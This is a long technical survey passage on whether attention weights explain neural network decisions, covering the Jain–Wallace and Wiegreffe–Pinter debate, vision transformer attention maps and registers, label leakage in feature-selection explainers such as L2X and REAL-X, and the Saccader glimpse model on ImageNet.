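The second test in "Attention is not Explanation" changed only the attention weights and left the encoder's output alone. One film review had a predicted probability of 0.01 of being positive. Across 100 shuffles of its weights, the median change in the output was 0.006. The paper also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. It measured the difference by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which cannot exceed 0.69, and for many texts the search got close to that limit. For the film review, it found weights that emphasised "was" instead of "waste", and the output was still 0.01.

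The diabetes notes were a partial exception. When the model classified a patient as diabetic, changing the weights usually changed the answer, probably because a few words in the note revealed the diagnosis.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to Jain and Wallace's search for other weights. A trained attention module computes its weights from the text, and the rest of the model learns alongside it. Jain and Wallace bypassed this module and picked new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce those weights. They acknowledged that the module might be unlikely to do so. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers one explanation, not the only one. For a 179-word review, the model uses 179 weights to produce one number, so it would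 be surprising if only one combination worked.

They proposed four tests, and the table has F1 scores from three of them. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

| Model and source of weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
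| Simple network, its own weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, the LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, an adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The first test was whether the model needs attention at all. Giving every word the same weight lowered the LSTM's score by about seven points on the diabetes dataset but only one on SST. On two news datasets the score fell by less than one point, and Wiegreffe and Pinter left those datasets out of the rest of the study because weights that hardly affect a model's performance can't explain much about it.

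Next they retrained the LSTM from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary by chance. The weights varied surprisingly little on SST but a lot for diabetes notes labelled negative, so it is less impressive that Jain and Wallace found very different weights for those notes.

The third test used a simple network that processes each word separately. The network did better with fixed weights taken from the LSTM than with weights it had learned itself, so the LSTM's weights contain information about which words matter for the task. This result does not show whether the LSTM itself relied on those words.

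In the fourth test, they met their own objection to Jain and Wallace by training a complete second model, the adversary, to match the first model's outputs on every text while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. On IMDb, one adversary had an F1 of 0.906. Its outputs differed from the original's by 0.014 on average, and its attention weights diverged from the original's by 0.405 on average. A trained model with quite different attention can therefore give nearly the same answers. The weights of more extreme adversaries, with a divergence of around 0.6, were mostly poor guides for the simple network, as the table's last row shows.

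Jain and Wallace showed that a recurrent model's weights do not, by themselves, identify the words its answer depended on. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the existence of other weights does not make the learned ones arbitrary, and that nobody can interpret a difference in weights without knowing how much they vary between training runs. They also conceded that their adversarial models should worry anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation". The remaining dispute is mostly about what "explanation" means. Alternative weights are a serious problem if an explanation has to be faithful, but not if it only has to be plausible.

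### How a small weight decides the answer

A sum of two terms is enough to reproduce both of Jain and Wallace's findings. Suppose a soft-attention model answers "dog" if its weighted sum is positive and "cat" if it is negative. Region A has weight 0.9 and value 1, and region B has weight 0.1 and value −20:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = 0.9 − 2 = −1.1

The answer is "cat". A would be nine times as bright as B on a heat map of the weights, but B determines the sign, so the weights rank the regions wrongly. Swapping the weights gives −17.9, which is still "cat". The answer would change only if A's weight rose above 0.95.

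The obvious fix is to include the values. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring the size of each weighted vector instead of the weight alone, which gives 0.9 for A and 2 for B in the example. Multiplying each weight by its gradient has a similar effect, because the gradient of the sum with respect to a weight is the value it multiplies. Serrano and Smith tested this in 2019 by removing words until a model's decision flipped. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), they found that weights combined with gradients predicted a word's importance better than weights alone.

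### Soft and hard attention in image captions

One of the claims Jain and Wallace wanted to examine was about images. In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) built a model that captions photographs word by word. A convolutional network first turns the photograph into a 14 by 14 grid of feature vectors. Before writing each word, the model computes a weight for each of the 196 positions. The soft version uses these weights to average the vectors. The hard version treats the weights as probabilities, samples a single position, and learns by a form of REINFORCE derived from the same lower bound as DRAM's.

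The hard version did slightly better on most measures of caption quality. On the COCO photographs, it scored 25.0 on BLEU-4, which counts overlaps of up to four words with human-written captions, and the soft version scored 24.3. Xu and colleagues wrote, based on a set of example images, that the attended regions matched human intuition very strongly and could help people understand the model's mistakes.

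Several details make those images harder to interpret. The soft model is trained with a penalty that pushes the total weight on each position, summed over the caption, toward 1, so some of the weight on a patch of background may be there to satisfy the penalty. Hard attention over features is also a much weaker restriction than hard attention over pixels, because the hard version still receives information from the rest of the photograph. In both versions, the memory starts from the average of all 196 vectors, and neighbouring vectors draw on heavily overlapping areas of the photograph. The hard version's caption could therefore mention a surfboard that was never at a sampled position.

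### Attention maps of vision transformers

Vision transformers cut the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and represent each as a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, each token takes in information from the others through soft attention. Many models add a class token, which belongs to no patch and provides the features for the final answer. The usual attention map plots the weights that the class token gives to each patch in the last layer. By then the tokens have exchanged information many times, so a token may contain little about the patch at its position, which is a stronger form of the problem with the LSTM.

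Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that the attention maps of several large models had bright spots in plain background. The spots belonged to a small share of tokens, about 2 percent in the model DINOv2, whose values were roughly ten times as large as those of other tokens. Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single tokens to test what information they held. A classifier could identify an ordinary token's position 41.7 percent of the time, but an outlier's only 22.8 percent. The outliers held more information about the image as a whole. On a dataset of aircraft types, a classifier identified the type from one outlier token 79.1 percent of the time, compared with 17.1 percent from an ordinary token. A bright patch of sky in such a map may therefore mean that the model has stored information about the aircraft there.

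Darcet and colleagues added a few spare tokens, called registers, which take over the storage. The outliers disappeared, the maps became smoother, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved slightly. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the outliers to particular neurons and moves those neurons' activity into an extra token without retraining. But registers have no position in the image, so a map over the patches leaves out whatever the class token takes from them and may be no more complete than before.

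Registers also do not make a vision transformer's highest-scoring patches more likely to fall on the object. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) scored each patch by how closely its final features resembled the class token. These scores are not attention weights, but people use maps of them in much the same way. The highest-scoring patch fell inside the box around the object in 42.7 percent of images for a vision transformer, 41.5 percent with registers, and 68.4 percent for a convolutional network. Blanking out up to 70 percent of the patches in the input image, highest scores first, did not reduce accuracy, but blanking out the lowest-scoring ones reduced it sharply.

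The masking test by Shi and colleagues indicates that the model hardly needs the background's pixels, but uses the background's tokens to hold information that came from the object. They describe the background patches as shortcuts, which could wrongly suggest that the model recognises a dog by the grass around it. A person who took the map at face value would also attribute the answer to the grass when it depended on the dog.

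### Are the maps faithful?

In recent tests, attention maps did better than random guessing but worse than the best alternatives. In the breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues, blocking regions in the order given by last-layer attention produced a score of 0.407, where lower is better. Random order scored 0.512, and the two best methods scored 0.336. Those two methods have an advantage because they produce a separate map for each possible diagnosis, while attention gives one map for all of them. When the researchers averaged the two methods' maps over the diagnoses, the scores worsened to 0.409 and 0.475, so neither did better than attention. The classifier was right only 57 percent of the time, so the ranking may not hold for stronger models.

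Attention rollout, a popular extension, multiplies the weights through all the layers and is meant to account for the mixing of tokens. It leaves out the values, so the problem of regions A and B remains. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) compares the effect of removing patches from least to most important with the effect of removing them in the reverse order. On ImageNet, rollout scored 0.27 and three other methods scored between 0.34 and 0.38, where higher is better. On two-class images from the VOC dataset, rollout scored 0.15 and the others scored at least 0.40.

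One advantage of rollout is that its maps barely change when the image changes slightly. Nishankar and colleagues found it the most stable of the 13 methods they tried on a standard vision transformer. Yet the peak of its map fell inside the box around the object in 64 percent of images, compared with 61 percent for a random point, so a very consistent map can still give almost no information about where the object is.

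Attention weights can still be useful despite these problems. *There is More to Attention* (2025) reports that statistically filtering the maps from different layers gives faithful and plausible explanations, so part of the problem may be how people combine the weights. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) suggests that regions with larger weights will often have larger effects, because a weight scales whatever a region contributes. The paper presents this as an intuition, not a proof, and it fails in the example with −20.

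### Which objections apply to glimpses

Jain and Wallace themselves suggested hard attention as a solution. They wrote that if a model selects a few inputs and discards the rest, the selected inputs are "by construction responsible" for the output. This answers the objection about small weights for glimpse models that cut their patches from the image itself, because a pixel outside those patches can affect the answer only by influencing which patches are selected.

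The objection also applies to the glimpses that the model does take. A sequence of six fixations does not show how much each contributed, and the fifth could outweigh the other five, just as region B outweighed region A. Mixing of information between positions is mainly a problem for models that sample features instead of pixels, such as Xu and colleagues' captioner.

Hard attention does not rule out alternative explanations. Suppose a glimpse model takes one glimpse at a zebra's head and answers "zebra", but would have given the same answer after a glimpse at its flank. The glimpse sequence correctly records that the pixels came from the head, but it does not show that the answer depended on choosing the head. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply can be made here too, since a second sufficient glimpse does not make the first one irrelevant. But claiming that the model answered "zebra" *because*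 its glimpse fell on the head requires knowing what happens with other glimpses, which Hassler and colleagues measured for FoAViS.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to hand-picked weights also applies to hand-picked glimpse locations. If a model fails on locations its own policy would never choose, the cause may be the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of its usual glimpses. Training a separate model avoids this problem. Mnih and colleagues trained one with random locations, and Wiegreffe and Pinter trained one with equal weights. However, the result is only an average over many inputs.

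## When the choice of location carries the answer

Jain and Wallace's argument for hard attention assumes that discarded inputs cannot affect the output. But the selector, the part of the model that chooses which inputs to keep, may have already processed the discarded ones, and its choice can depend on them. In the extreme case, the selector classifies the image on its own and encodes the class in its selection, so the content of the selected region contributes nothing. Researchers have found this in models that select individual pixels. The architecture of glimpse models often allows it too, but whether it happens is an open question.

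### One pixel per digit

In *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues studied models with two parts. A selector processes the whole input and decides which features, such as pixels, to keep. A predictor receives the kept features, with the others masked, and gives the answer. Two earlier methods, L2X and INVASE, train the two parts together. L2X keeps a fixed number of features, while INVASE penalizes each one it keeps. Users treat the kept features as the explanation.

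Jethani and colleagues trained L2X on 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits and let it keep one pixel per image. The predictor named the digit correctly 96.0 percent of the time. The value of one pixel can't identify a digit, but there are 784 pixels and only ten digits, so the selector can keep one pixel for every 0, another for every 1, and so on, while the predictor learns which position goes with which digit. Jethani and colleagues also proved more generally that if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, a jointly trained model with a penalty on the number of features it keeps does best by keeping at most one.

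EVAL-X is a check for methods that encode the answer in their choice of pixels. It is a separate predictor, trained on images of digits in which each pixel is kept or removed by a coin flip. Because the coin flips are unrelated to the digit, EVAL-X learns to rely on the values of the pixels it receives. Researchers then give it the pixels that a method selected and measure its accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy, own predictor | Accuracy, EVAL-X |
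|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's 11.4 percent is close to chance for ten digits. Jethani and colleagues propose REAL-X as a remedy. Its predictor learns from random selections, as in EVAL-X, and its selector learns to choose pixels that help that predictor. BASE-X, a control, uses the same optimisation method as REAL-X but trains the predictor and selector together, so joint training probably accounts for most of the 30-point gap between the two methods.

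The same thing happened on chest X-rays, where the task was to tell enlarged hearts from normal ones. L2X was 75.0 percent accurate with its own predictor but only 54.0 percent accurate under EVAL-X, where guessing would give about 50. Two radiologists also ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays, giving REAL-X an average rank of 1.08 and L2X 3.57. The ranking measures how plausible the selections look, so the drop in accuracy is better evidence that L2X's selections encode the answer.

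Retraining a new predictor on the selected pixels would not expose the code, because the new predictor could learn it too.

### Left for A, right for B

A glimpse model could do the same with fixations. Suppose a model has to tell class A from class B, and all its images have blank margins. The selector receives the whole image and places one glimpse, in the left margin for A and in the right margin for B. The classifier uses only the glimpse's horizontal coordinate, which is negative on the left and positive on the right. It classifies every image correctly, although every patch it receives is blank.

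Anyone who looked at the patches would notice something wrong. But the selector could just as well choose an animal's left ear for A and its right ear for B, and then the glimpse sequences would look sensible.

Some of the usual tests would miss this:

- Hold the fixation fixed and alter the pixels outside the glimpse. The answer stays the same, as it should in a model that uses only its glimpses.
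- Replace the model's fixations with random ones. Accuracy falls to 50 percent, which could easily pass for evidence that the content of the chosen glimpses matters.
- Blank the glimpse but keep its coordinates. Accuracy stays at 100 percent, which reveals that the pixels contribute nothing.

A choice among n locations carries at most log₂ n bits. Saccader chooses among 361 locations, so one fixation carries up to 8.5 bits, slightly less than the 10 or so needed to name one of 1,000 classes. Two fixations give 361 × 361 = 130,321 ordered pairs, or up to 17 bits, which is more than enough. These figures are upper limits on what the locations can convey to a classifier that has access to them. They are not evidence that Saccader or any other trained model encodes the class in its choice of locations.

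There are reasons to doubt that a full code would develop. Mnih and colleagues tried fixed sets of locations for RAM and found it hard to learn policies over more than 25 of them, which would limit each fixation to 4.6 bits. Sampling locations randomly during training also adds noise to any code. The proof by Jethani and colleagues depends on a penalty for keeping features, but many glimpse models take a fixed number of glimpses and have no penalty for using their content. A glimpse can also show a dog's face, which is more useful to a classifier than a single pixel.

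But a partial code would need much less information. If a classifier has narrowed the answer to two similar breeds, one bit is enough to decide between them, and shifting the glimpse to one side or the other could supply it.

### What counts as encoding

Partial codes are hard to recognise by eye, so a definition helps. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, compare two predictions of the label y. One uses only the content a of a region v. The other also uses the fact that the selector chose v, written E = 1. The selection encodes information if the two differ for selections that actually occur:

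p(y | content of v is a, E = 1) ≠ p(y | content of v is a)

One of their experiments shows how this can happen even when every selected patch is relevant. They assembled images from four patches, with colours on the left and photographs of cats or dogs on the right. The upper-right animal determines the label if the upper-left patch is blue, and the lower-right animal does if it is red. A selector could check the colour and pass on only the animal that determines the label.

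Suppose the selector passes on an upper-right dog, and that both colours and both animals are equally common. The dog alone makes the label "dog" 75 percent likely, because it determines the label half the time, and the other animal, which determines it the rest of the time, is a dog half the time. But the selector's choice of the upper patch reveals that the colour is blue, so the label is certainly "dog". The other 25 percentage points come from the colour, which is in a patch the explanation leaves out.

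This kind of encoding seems a more realistic worry for glimpse models than glimpses at blank margins. For example, grass could steer Saccader to a patch with a dog. In a medical example from Jethani and colleagues, a blood test for heart injury can determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative for a patient with chest pain. An explanation that shows only the scan leaves out the test result that made it relevant.

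REAL-X is only a partial remedy. On simulated data with a variable that switches between two sets of relevant features, REAL-X selected the switch every time, while L2X did so in 24 to 62 percent of cases and INVASE in 38 to 47 percent. But REAL-X could select as many features as it needed. When Puli and colleagues restricted it to one of an image's four patches, it gave its predictor the relevant animal and left out the colour on every image in the dataset. The predictor had trained on random selections, so it could not learn that receiving an upper patch meant the colour was blue. The colour still affected the answer by determining which animal the predictor received. Glimpse models can usually select only a small part of an image too, so training the classifier on random glimpses would not make their selections complete.

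EVAL-X has a related weakness. Puli and colleagues proved that the selection with the best possible EVAL-X score does not encode, but an encoding selection can still score higher than one that doesn't encode. In the animal experiment, where scores closer to zero are better, the selector that hid the colour scored −0.41 and one that always showed the lower-right patch scored −0.61. Their own measure, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for how much the choice reveals beyond the content. It reversed the order, giving the two selectors −0.87 and −0.61 respectively. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that people can also exploit EVAL-X deliberately. Ten-token explanations, built only to signal a text model's predicted label, reached 83.7 percent accuracy under EVAL-X on the Movies dataset. A high EVAL-X score therefore doesn't rule out encoding, though a low score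 is good evidence of it.

### The route through DRAM

In DRAM, the house-number model, Ba and colleagues kept the overview of the image from reaching the classifier directly, but an indirect route remains:

low-resolution copy of the image → context network → upper recurrent layer → location → location features → lower recurrent layer → classifier

Sermanet and colleagues, who used nearly the same design for dog breeds, state that the overview reaches the classifier only through the coordinates. Location is "low bandwidth" compared with the pixels, as Ba and colleagues say, but a class label also needs little bandwidth. Their test with pairs of digits had 55 possible answers, or 5.8 bits. Even if the classifier could distinguish only 25 places, two fixations would allow 625 combinations, more than enough to encode the answer.

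The dog-breed model's training could also let such a code develop. The layers that produce its coordinates learn partly by policy gradient and partly by backpropagation from the lower recurrent layer at the next step. That layer takes the coordinates as input, so the label's error signal can adjust them for their direct effect on the layer, apart from the effect of the image patch they select.

None of this shows that DRAM relies on the route. The overview reduced its error on digit pairs, but better placed glimpses could explain the whole reduction. The size of the reduction also doesn't set an upper bound on leakage, because a model with an overview might use the coordinates more and the pixels less than a model without one.

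No published experiment appears to measure this kind of leakage in a glimpse model. The closest test is in *Pre-training Attention Mechanisms* (Lindsey, 2017), which used a model that takes ten adjustable glimpses of a digit in a 100-by-100 image. Lindsey saved each glimpse with the five numbers that set its position, spacing, blur and intensity, then trained a second network to name the digit from these records. This network was right 95.4 percent of the time when the glimpses came from a model trained only to classify, and 98.6 percent when they came from one that had first learned to reconstruct images. Lindsey concluded that the pretrained model chose more informative glimpses. But the second network received both the content of the glimpses and their settings, so we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed.

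Repeating the test with only the five numbers would show how much the locations reveal about the digit. It wouldn't prove that the original classifier uses them, because a policy that follows a digit's strokes produces different locations for a 7 than for a 0, whatever the classifier does with the coordinates. Testing whether the classifier uses them would require keeping it as trained and changing the coordinates without changing the pixels, or the reverse.

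### Blocking or testing the route

The simplest remedy is to withhold the coordinates from the classifier. This stops the left-or-right code, but it can also remove information the classifier needs, because the same content can mean different things in different places. Puli and colleagues point out that a heart rate of 110 is possible in a healthy patient, while a body temperature of 110°F is nearly always fatal. A patch can also reveal its position through its content, for instance if it includes the edge of the image.

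Even when the coordinates are hidden, a selector can still signal the answer through the content it selects. Puli and colleagues describe a film review that calls the film "not great" and the writer's day "terrible". A selector could use the first phrase to identify the review as negative and then pass on "terrible", which is a stronger sign of a negative review but describes the writer's day, not the film. A glimpse model could similarly identify a dog from an overview and then select a patch of lawn because its classifier associates lawns with dogs.

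Another remedy is to train the classifier on random glimpses, as REAL-X does with pixels. A random location is unrelated to the class, so the classifier can't learn to infer the class from it. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) object in *Hide&Seek* that the predictor must then handle a number of possible selections that grows exponentially with the number of features. They keep joint training and change what replaces the discarded features. Most earlier methods fill the gaps with a fixed value such as zero, and that value can become a signal. In their example, a café's profit depends on different drinks in warm and cool weather. A selector could set the temperature to zero on every warm day, and the predictor would learn that zero means warm. The explanation would then omit the temperature even though the prediction depended on it.

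Hide&Seek instead fills the gaps with random values drawn from each feature's normal range, which makes a gap harder to recognise. Guaranteeing that gaps can't be recognised would require values that also fit the rest of the input. Ellinson and colleagues use the simpler method of drawing each value independently, and report no leakage in their experiments, including those with highly correlated features.

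Their point about blanks matters for the most direct test of a trained glimpse model, which is to keep its locations and remove the content. Patches taken from other images at the same locations would be more natural replacements than black squares. If the model's answers still tend to match the original image's class, the locations carry information about that class.

### Choosing only from earlier glimpses

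The strictest remedy is to limit what the selector receives. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning*, proved that a selection leaks nothing if and only if its probability depends solely on the values it includes. They illustrate a violation with two independent numbers, each 0 or 1, whose sum is the label:

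| Numbers | What the selector shows | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | the first number, 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | the second number, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | the second number, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | nothing | 0 |

The predictor can always give the correct sum, though it never receives both numbers. If the first number is 1, the sum could be 1 or 2. But this selector shows that 1 only when the second number is also 1, so the predictor can infer that the sum is 2.

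One way to satisfy the condition is to select values step by step, basing each choice only on what earlier steps revealed and never withdrawing a selection. Oosterhuis and colleagues proved that this procedure cannot leak. Unselected values never influence the choices, so the choices can't reveal more about them than the selected values already do.

RAM works this way if its starting point doesn't depend on the image and we count the blurred surrounds as part of its glimpses. DRAM does not, because it processes the low-resolution copy of the image before its first fixation. We could count that copy as the first glimpse, but then the evidence would begin with a blurred version of the whole image.

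Choosing well is harder for a selector that has access only to earlier glimpses, since it must judge a place before getting any pixels from it. Rangrej and Clark (2021), in *Probabilistic Hard Attention Model For Sequentially Observed Scenes*, use expected information gain, which measures how much a glimpse at location l should change the class probabilities on average:

EIG(l) = average over possible contents g of KL[ p(y | g, l, earlier glimpses) ‖ p(y | earlier glimpses) ]

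KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first set of probabilities is from the second. Suppose two classes are equally likely, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty. If a glimpse would leave the model 90 percent confident in one class, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits

and the gain is 0.53 bits. A glimpse that would leave it only 60 percent confident gains 0.03 bits. If a location has an even chance of producing 90 percent confidence or of changing nothing, its expected gain is half of 0.53, or about 0.27 bits.

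Rangrej and Clark's model estimates the gain in three steps:

1. It uses its memory of earlier glimpses to generate plausible features for every location in the image, and repeats this 20 times.
2. For each location and each version, it computes what the class probabilities would become after a glimpse there.
3. It averages the changes and takes a real glimpse at the location with the largest average.

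The classifier's features depend partly on the glimpse coordinates, but the coordinates can't add new information about unseen pixels, because the first location is random and the model computes each later one from its memory and random samples. The model uses complete images in training to learn what features to expect, but it uses only the glimpses to classify a new image.

On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, the model took seven 8-by-8-pixel glimpses that together covered less than 44 percent of the image. It classified about 8 in 10 images correctly, compared with about 9 in 10 for a convolutional network given the whole image.

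Rangrej and Clark also compared policies without relying on each model's own classifier. They masked everything outside the glimpses and gave the result to a single convolutional network trained on complete images. That network could not have learned a code with any of the selectors. However, heavily masked images are unlike its training data. Glimpses from Rangrej and Clark's model led to higher accuracy than RAM's or random ones on all five datasets. RAM's glimpses were better than random for house-number digits but worse than random on the natural photographs. Rangrej and Clark suggest that RAM has difficulty with scenes that contain several objects or repeated patterns. Whatever the cause, a policy without leakage can still choose uninformative places.

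*Near-Optimal Glimpse Sequences for Improved Hard Attention Neural Network Training* (Harvey, Teng and Wood, 2019) is an earlier use of the same principle. Harvey, Teng and Wood compute good fixations in advance and use them to teach a RAM-like network. They choose the location with the lowest expected uncertainty about the label after the glimpse, which is also the one with the highest expected gain, because the uncertainty before the glimpse is the same for every location. To guess what the unseen parts might contain, they search 1.5 million generated images for ones that match the glimpses so far. A classifier trained on random locations then estimates how uncertain the label would remain. The calculation uses neither the correct label nor the image's unseen pixels, so the fixations cannot encode them.

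Networks trained with these sequences learned faster than the baselines and had competitive accuracy. On photographs of faces, their later glimpses spread over the informative regions, while RAM's fell almost uniformly across the image. Both kinds of network used the same first location for every test image, as Harvey and colleagues expected, because neither had received any part of the image yet. If another model's first fixation changes systematically from one image to the next, its selector has already received information that isn't in the glimpse sequence.

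Even when a selector passes this check, the role of each glimpse can be unclear. Suppose the first glimpse contains a dog's ear, the policy then always moves left for dogs, and the classifier relies on the second glimpse's coordinate. All the evidence came from the first glimpse, but the sequence lists both patches without distinguishing their roles. Most hard-attention models don't even ensure that the evidence came from the listed glimpses because, as Rangrej and Clark note, they process the complete image, sometimes at low resolution, before choosing where to glimpse.

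## Saccader: glimpses on ImageNet photographs

Five years after RAM, glimpse models still worked mainly on digits. ImageNet is much harder, with about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, including more than 100 dog breeds. The 2014 dog-breed model worked on ordinary photographs, but its best version used one coarse patch that covered most of the picture. Elsayed, Kornblith and Le built Saccader in 2019 to get good accuracy on ImageNet from patches small enough for their locations to be informative.

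### Why the reward was too rare

Elsayed and colleagues say policy gradient fails on ImageNet because there are too many possible actions and the reward is sparse. Saccader chooses from 361 locations, so there are about two quadrillion possible ordered sequences of six different glimpses. Random guessing gets the right digit for one image in 10, but the right ImageNet class for only one in 1,000. With a baseline of 0.001, the factor R − b in the REINFORCE rule is −0.001 after a wrong answer and 0.999 after a right one, so the large updates come from one image in 1,000.

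Harvey and colleagues add that the noise in these updates is especially harmful for long sequences. They note that many designs try to make learning easier by letting the selector process the whole image first, as Saccader does.

Training the classifier first makes rewards more frequent. But when Elsayed and colleagues started policy gradient with only the classifier trained, the resulting model was less accurate than one whose selector had also been pretrained. The selector needed reasonable starting locations, and they wanted to find these without location labels.

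### A classifier limited to 77 pixels

Saccader's classifier is a modified BagNet, a type of network designed to be easy to explain (Brendel and Bethge, 2019, *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*). In an ordinary convolutional network, most layers combine neighbouring positions through 3-by-3 filters, so after dozens of layers a single feature can depend on much of the photograph. BagNet replaces most of these with 1-by-1 filters, which don't combine neighbours, so each of its final features depends only on a small square of the image, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide depending on the version. The network scores every class from each square, then averages each class's scores over all the squares.

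The average ignores how the squares are arranged. Brendel and Bethge point out that five unconnected wheels give a BagNet stronger evidence of a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle does. Yet the version with 33-pixel squares ranked the correct class in its top five for 87.6 percent of ImageNet photographs.

Averaging also lets us calculate exactly how much each square contributes to the final score. Some of the evidence this revealed is not what a person would guess. BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people in these photographs tend to hold up the fish. One BagNet labelled a photograph of a cleaver "Granny Smith" because the edges of some green cucumber pieces looked like apples.

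Saccader's representation network is a BagNet with squares of 77 by 77 pixels, spaced 8 pixels apart. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels fits 19 across and 19 down, which gives the 361 locations. At each location, the network computes 2,048 features, compresses them to 512 and turns those into 1,000 class scores. Saccader predicts the class with the highest average score over the locations it selects.

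The classifier never receives a patch's coordinates, so the selector can't convey the class through location alone, as it could in RAM or DRAM. It could still bias the prediction towards a class through the content of the patches it picks.

Because Saccader averages the scores from its glimpses, a reader can also see which glimpse decided the answer. In an invented example, the two leading classes are "husky" and "wolf", and six glimpses give "husky" a lead of 1, 1, 0.5, −0.5, −6 and 1 points. The average lead is −0.5, so Saccader answers "wolf". Without the fifth glimpse, the average would be 0.6 and the answer "husky". Anyone with the model can do the same calculation for a real photograph. An explanation should include the scores of the six squares, because the squares alone don't show which glimpse decided the answer. RAM and DRAM mix their glimpses in a recurrent memory, so their answers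 can't be broken down this way.

Hassler and colleagues note that when a model averages over glimpses, earlier glimpses can't change how it uses later ones, which limits its ability to relate one glimpse to another. For example, an average over patches ignores how dense tissue is distributed across a whole breast scan. A reviewer of the paper by Elsayed and colleagues noted that diagnosing cancer may depend on both that distribution and the border of a lesion.

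### How Saccader picks its patches

The attention network starts from the same 2,048 features per location but also combines features from neighbouring locations. Two of its four layers have filters that reach two grid positions in every direction, so each output can depend on a region about 141 pixels wide. Saccader mixes these outputs, the "where" features, with the classifier's 512 "what" features to get a list F of 512 numbers for each location.

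The last component, called the Saccader cell, turns F into a sequence of fixations. It keeps a map C with a 1 at every location it has already selected and a 0 everywhere else. At each step it does the following:

1. It scores every location by F · a / √512 − 100,000 × C, where a is a learned list of weights. It then converts the scores into location weights that add up to 1.
2. It uses these weights to average F over the whole image, and converts the 512 averages into a list h of feature weights.
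3. It scores every location again, this time by F · h − 100,000 × C, and converts the scores into probabilities. These form the fixation policy.

When classifying a new image, Saccader selects the most probable location. The penalty of 100,000 reduces the probability of selecting an earlier location again to practically zero.

Saccader computes F once, from the whole photograph, and only C changes between steps, so the cell could list all six locations before the classifier scored any of them. In RAM, by contrast, the location of a glimpse can depend on what the previous glimpse showed. The order of Saccader's fixations also doesn't affect its answer, which averages the scores from all six. Its sequence is therefore closer to a shortlist than to a search.

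The penalty keeps Saccader from choosing the same location twice, but it can still choose patches that show mostly the same content. Two patches 8 pixels apart share 90 percent of their area. In Saccader's most accurate version, six patches would cover about 70 percent of the photograph if none overlapped, but on average they cover only 29 percent. The patches must therefore overlap heavily, so they provide much less separate evidence than six non-overlapping patches would.

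### Three stages of training

Elsayed and colleagues train Saccader in three stages. Each has its own loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible. (The formulas below leave out a standard penalty on large weights.)

The first stage trains only the representation network. It learns to classify photographs from the average score over all 361 locations:

J₁ = −log p(correct label | average over 361 locations)

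The second stage keeps that network fixed and trains the selector. For each photograph, the procedure takes the highest class score at every location, whichever class it belongs to, and sorts the locations from highest to lowest. The selector learns to output the first 12 locations, l*₁ to l*₁₂, in that order:

J₂ = −Σ log π(l*ₜ | image, locations already selected), for t = 1 to 12

Here π is the probability that the fixation policy gives to a location.

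The third stage trains everything together with six glimpses. One term improves the classifier on the selected patches, and the other is the REINFORCE rule:

J₃ = −log p(correct label | average over 6 locations) − (R − b) Σ log π(lₜ | image, locations already selected)

R is the same reward as in RAM, and b is the model's average accuracy on the current batch. The procedure samples two sequences for each image and adds up their REINFORCE terms.

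The second stage solves the problem of rare rewards because J₂ gives the selector a target for every glimpse in every photograph. These targets are the places where the classifier responds most strongly to any class, including a wrong one, because J₂ doesn't contain the correct label. So the selector learns to fixate a cucumber if the classifier mistakes it for an apple, and fingers if the classifier uses them to recognise a tench.

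Saccader's initial fixations therefore derive from what its classifier already responds to. This is better for finding out what the model uses than pretraining the selector on boxes that people drew around objects, which would make the fixations look right whatever the classifier relied on. But the selector and classifier agree at first because the selector learned from the classifier, which weakens any claim that the selector found the important regions independently.

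One reviewer of the paper by Elsayed and colleagues objected that this stage "introduces a strong bias and creates a self-feedback loop", but later wrote that the response to the review had dealt with most of the concern. The third stage weakens the loop because its reward depends on the correct label. The trained policy also differs from the ranking it started with. Ranking locations by score tends to cluster patches around a few features, while the trained policy covers more varied ones.

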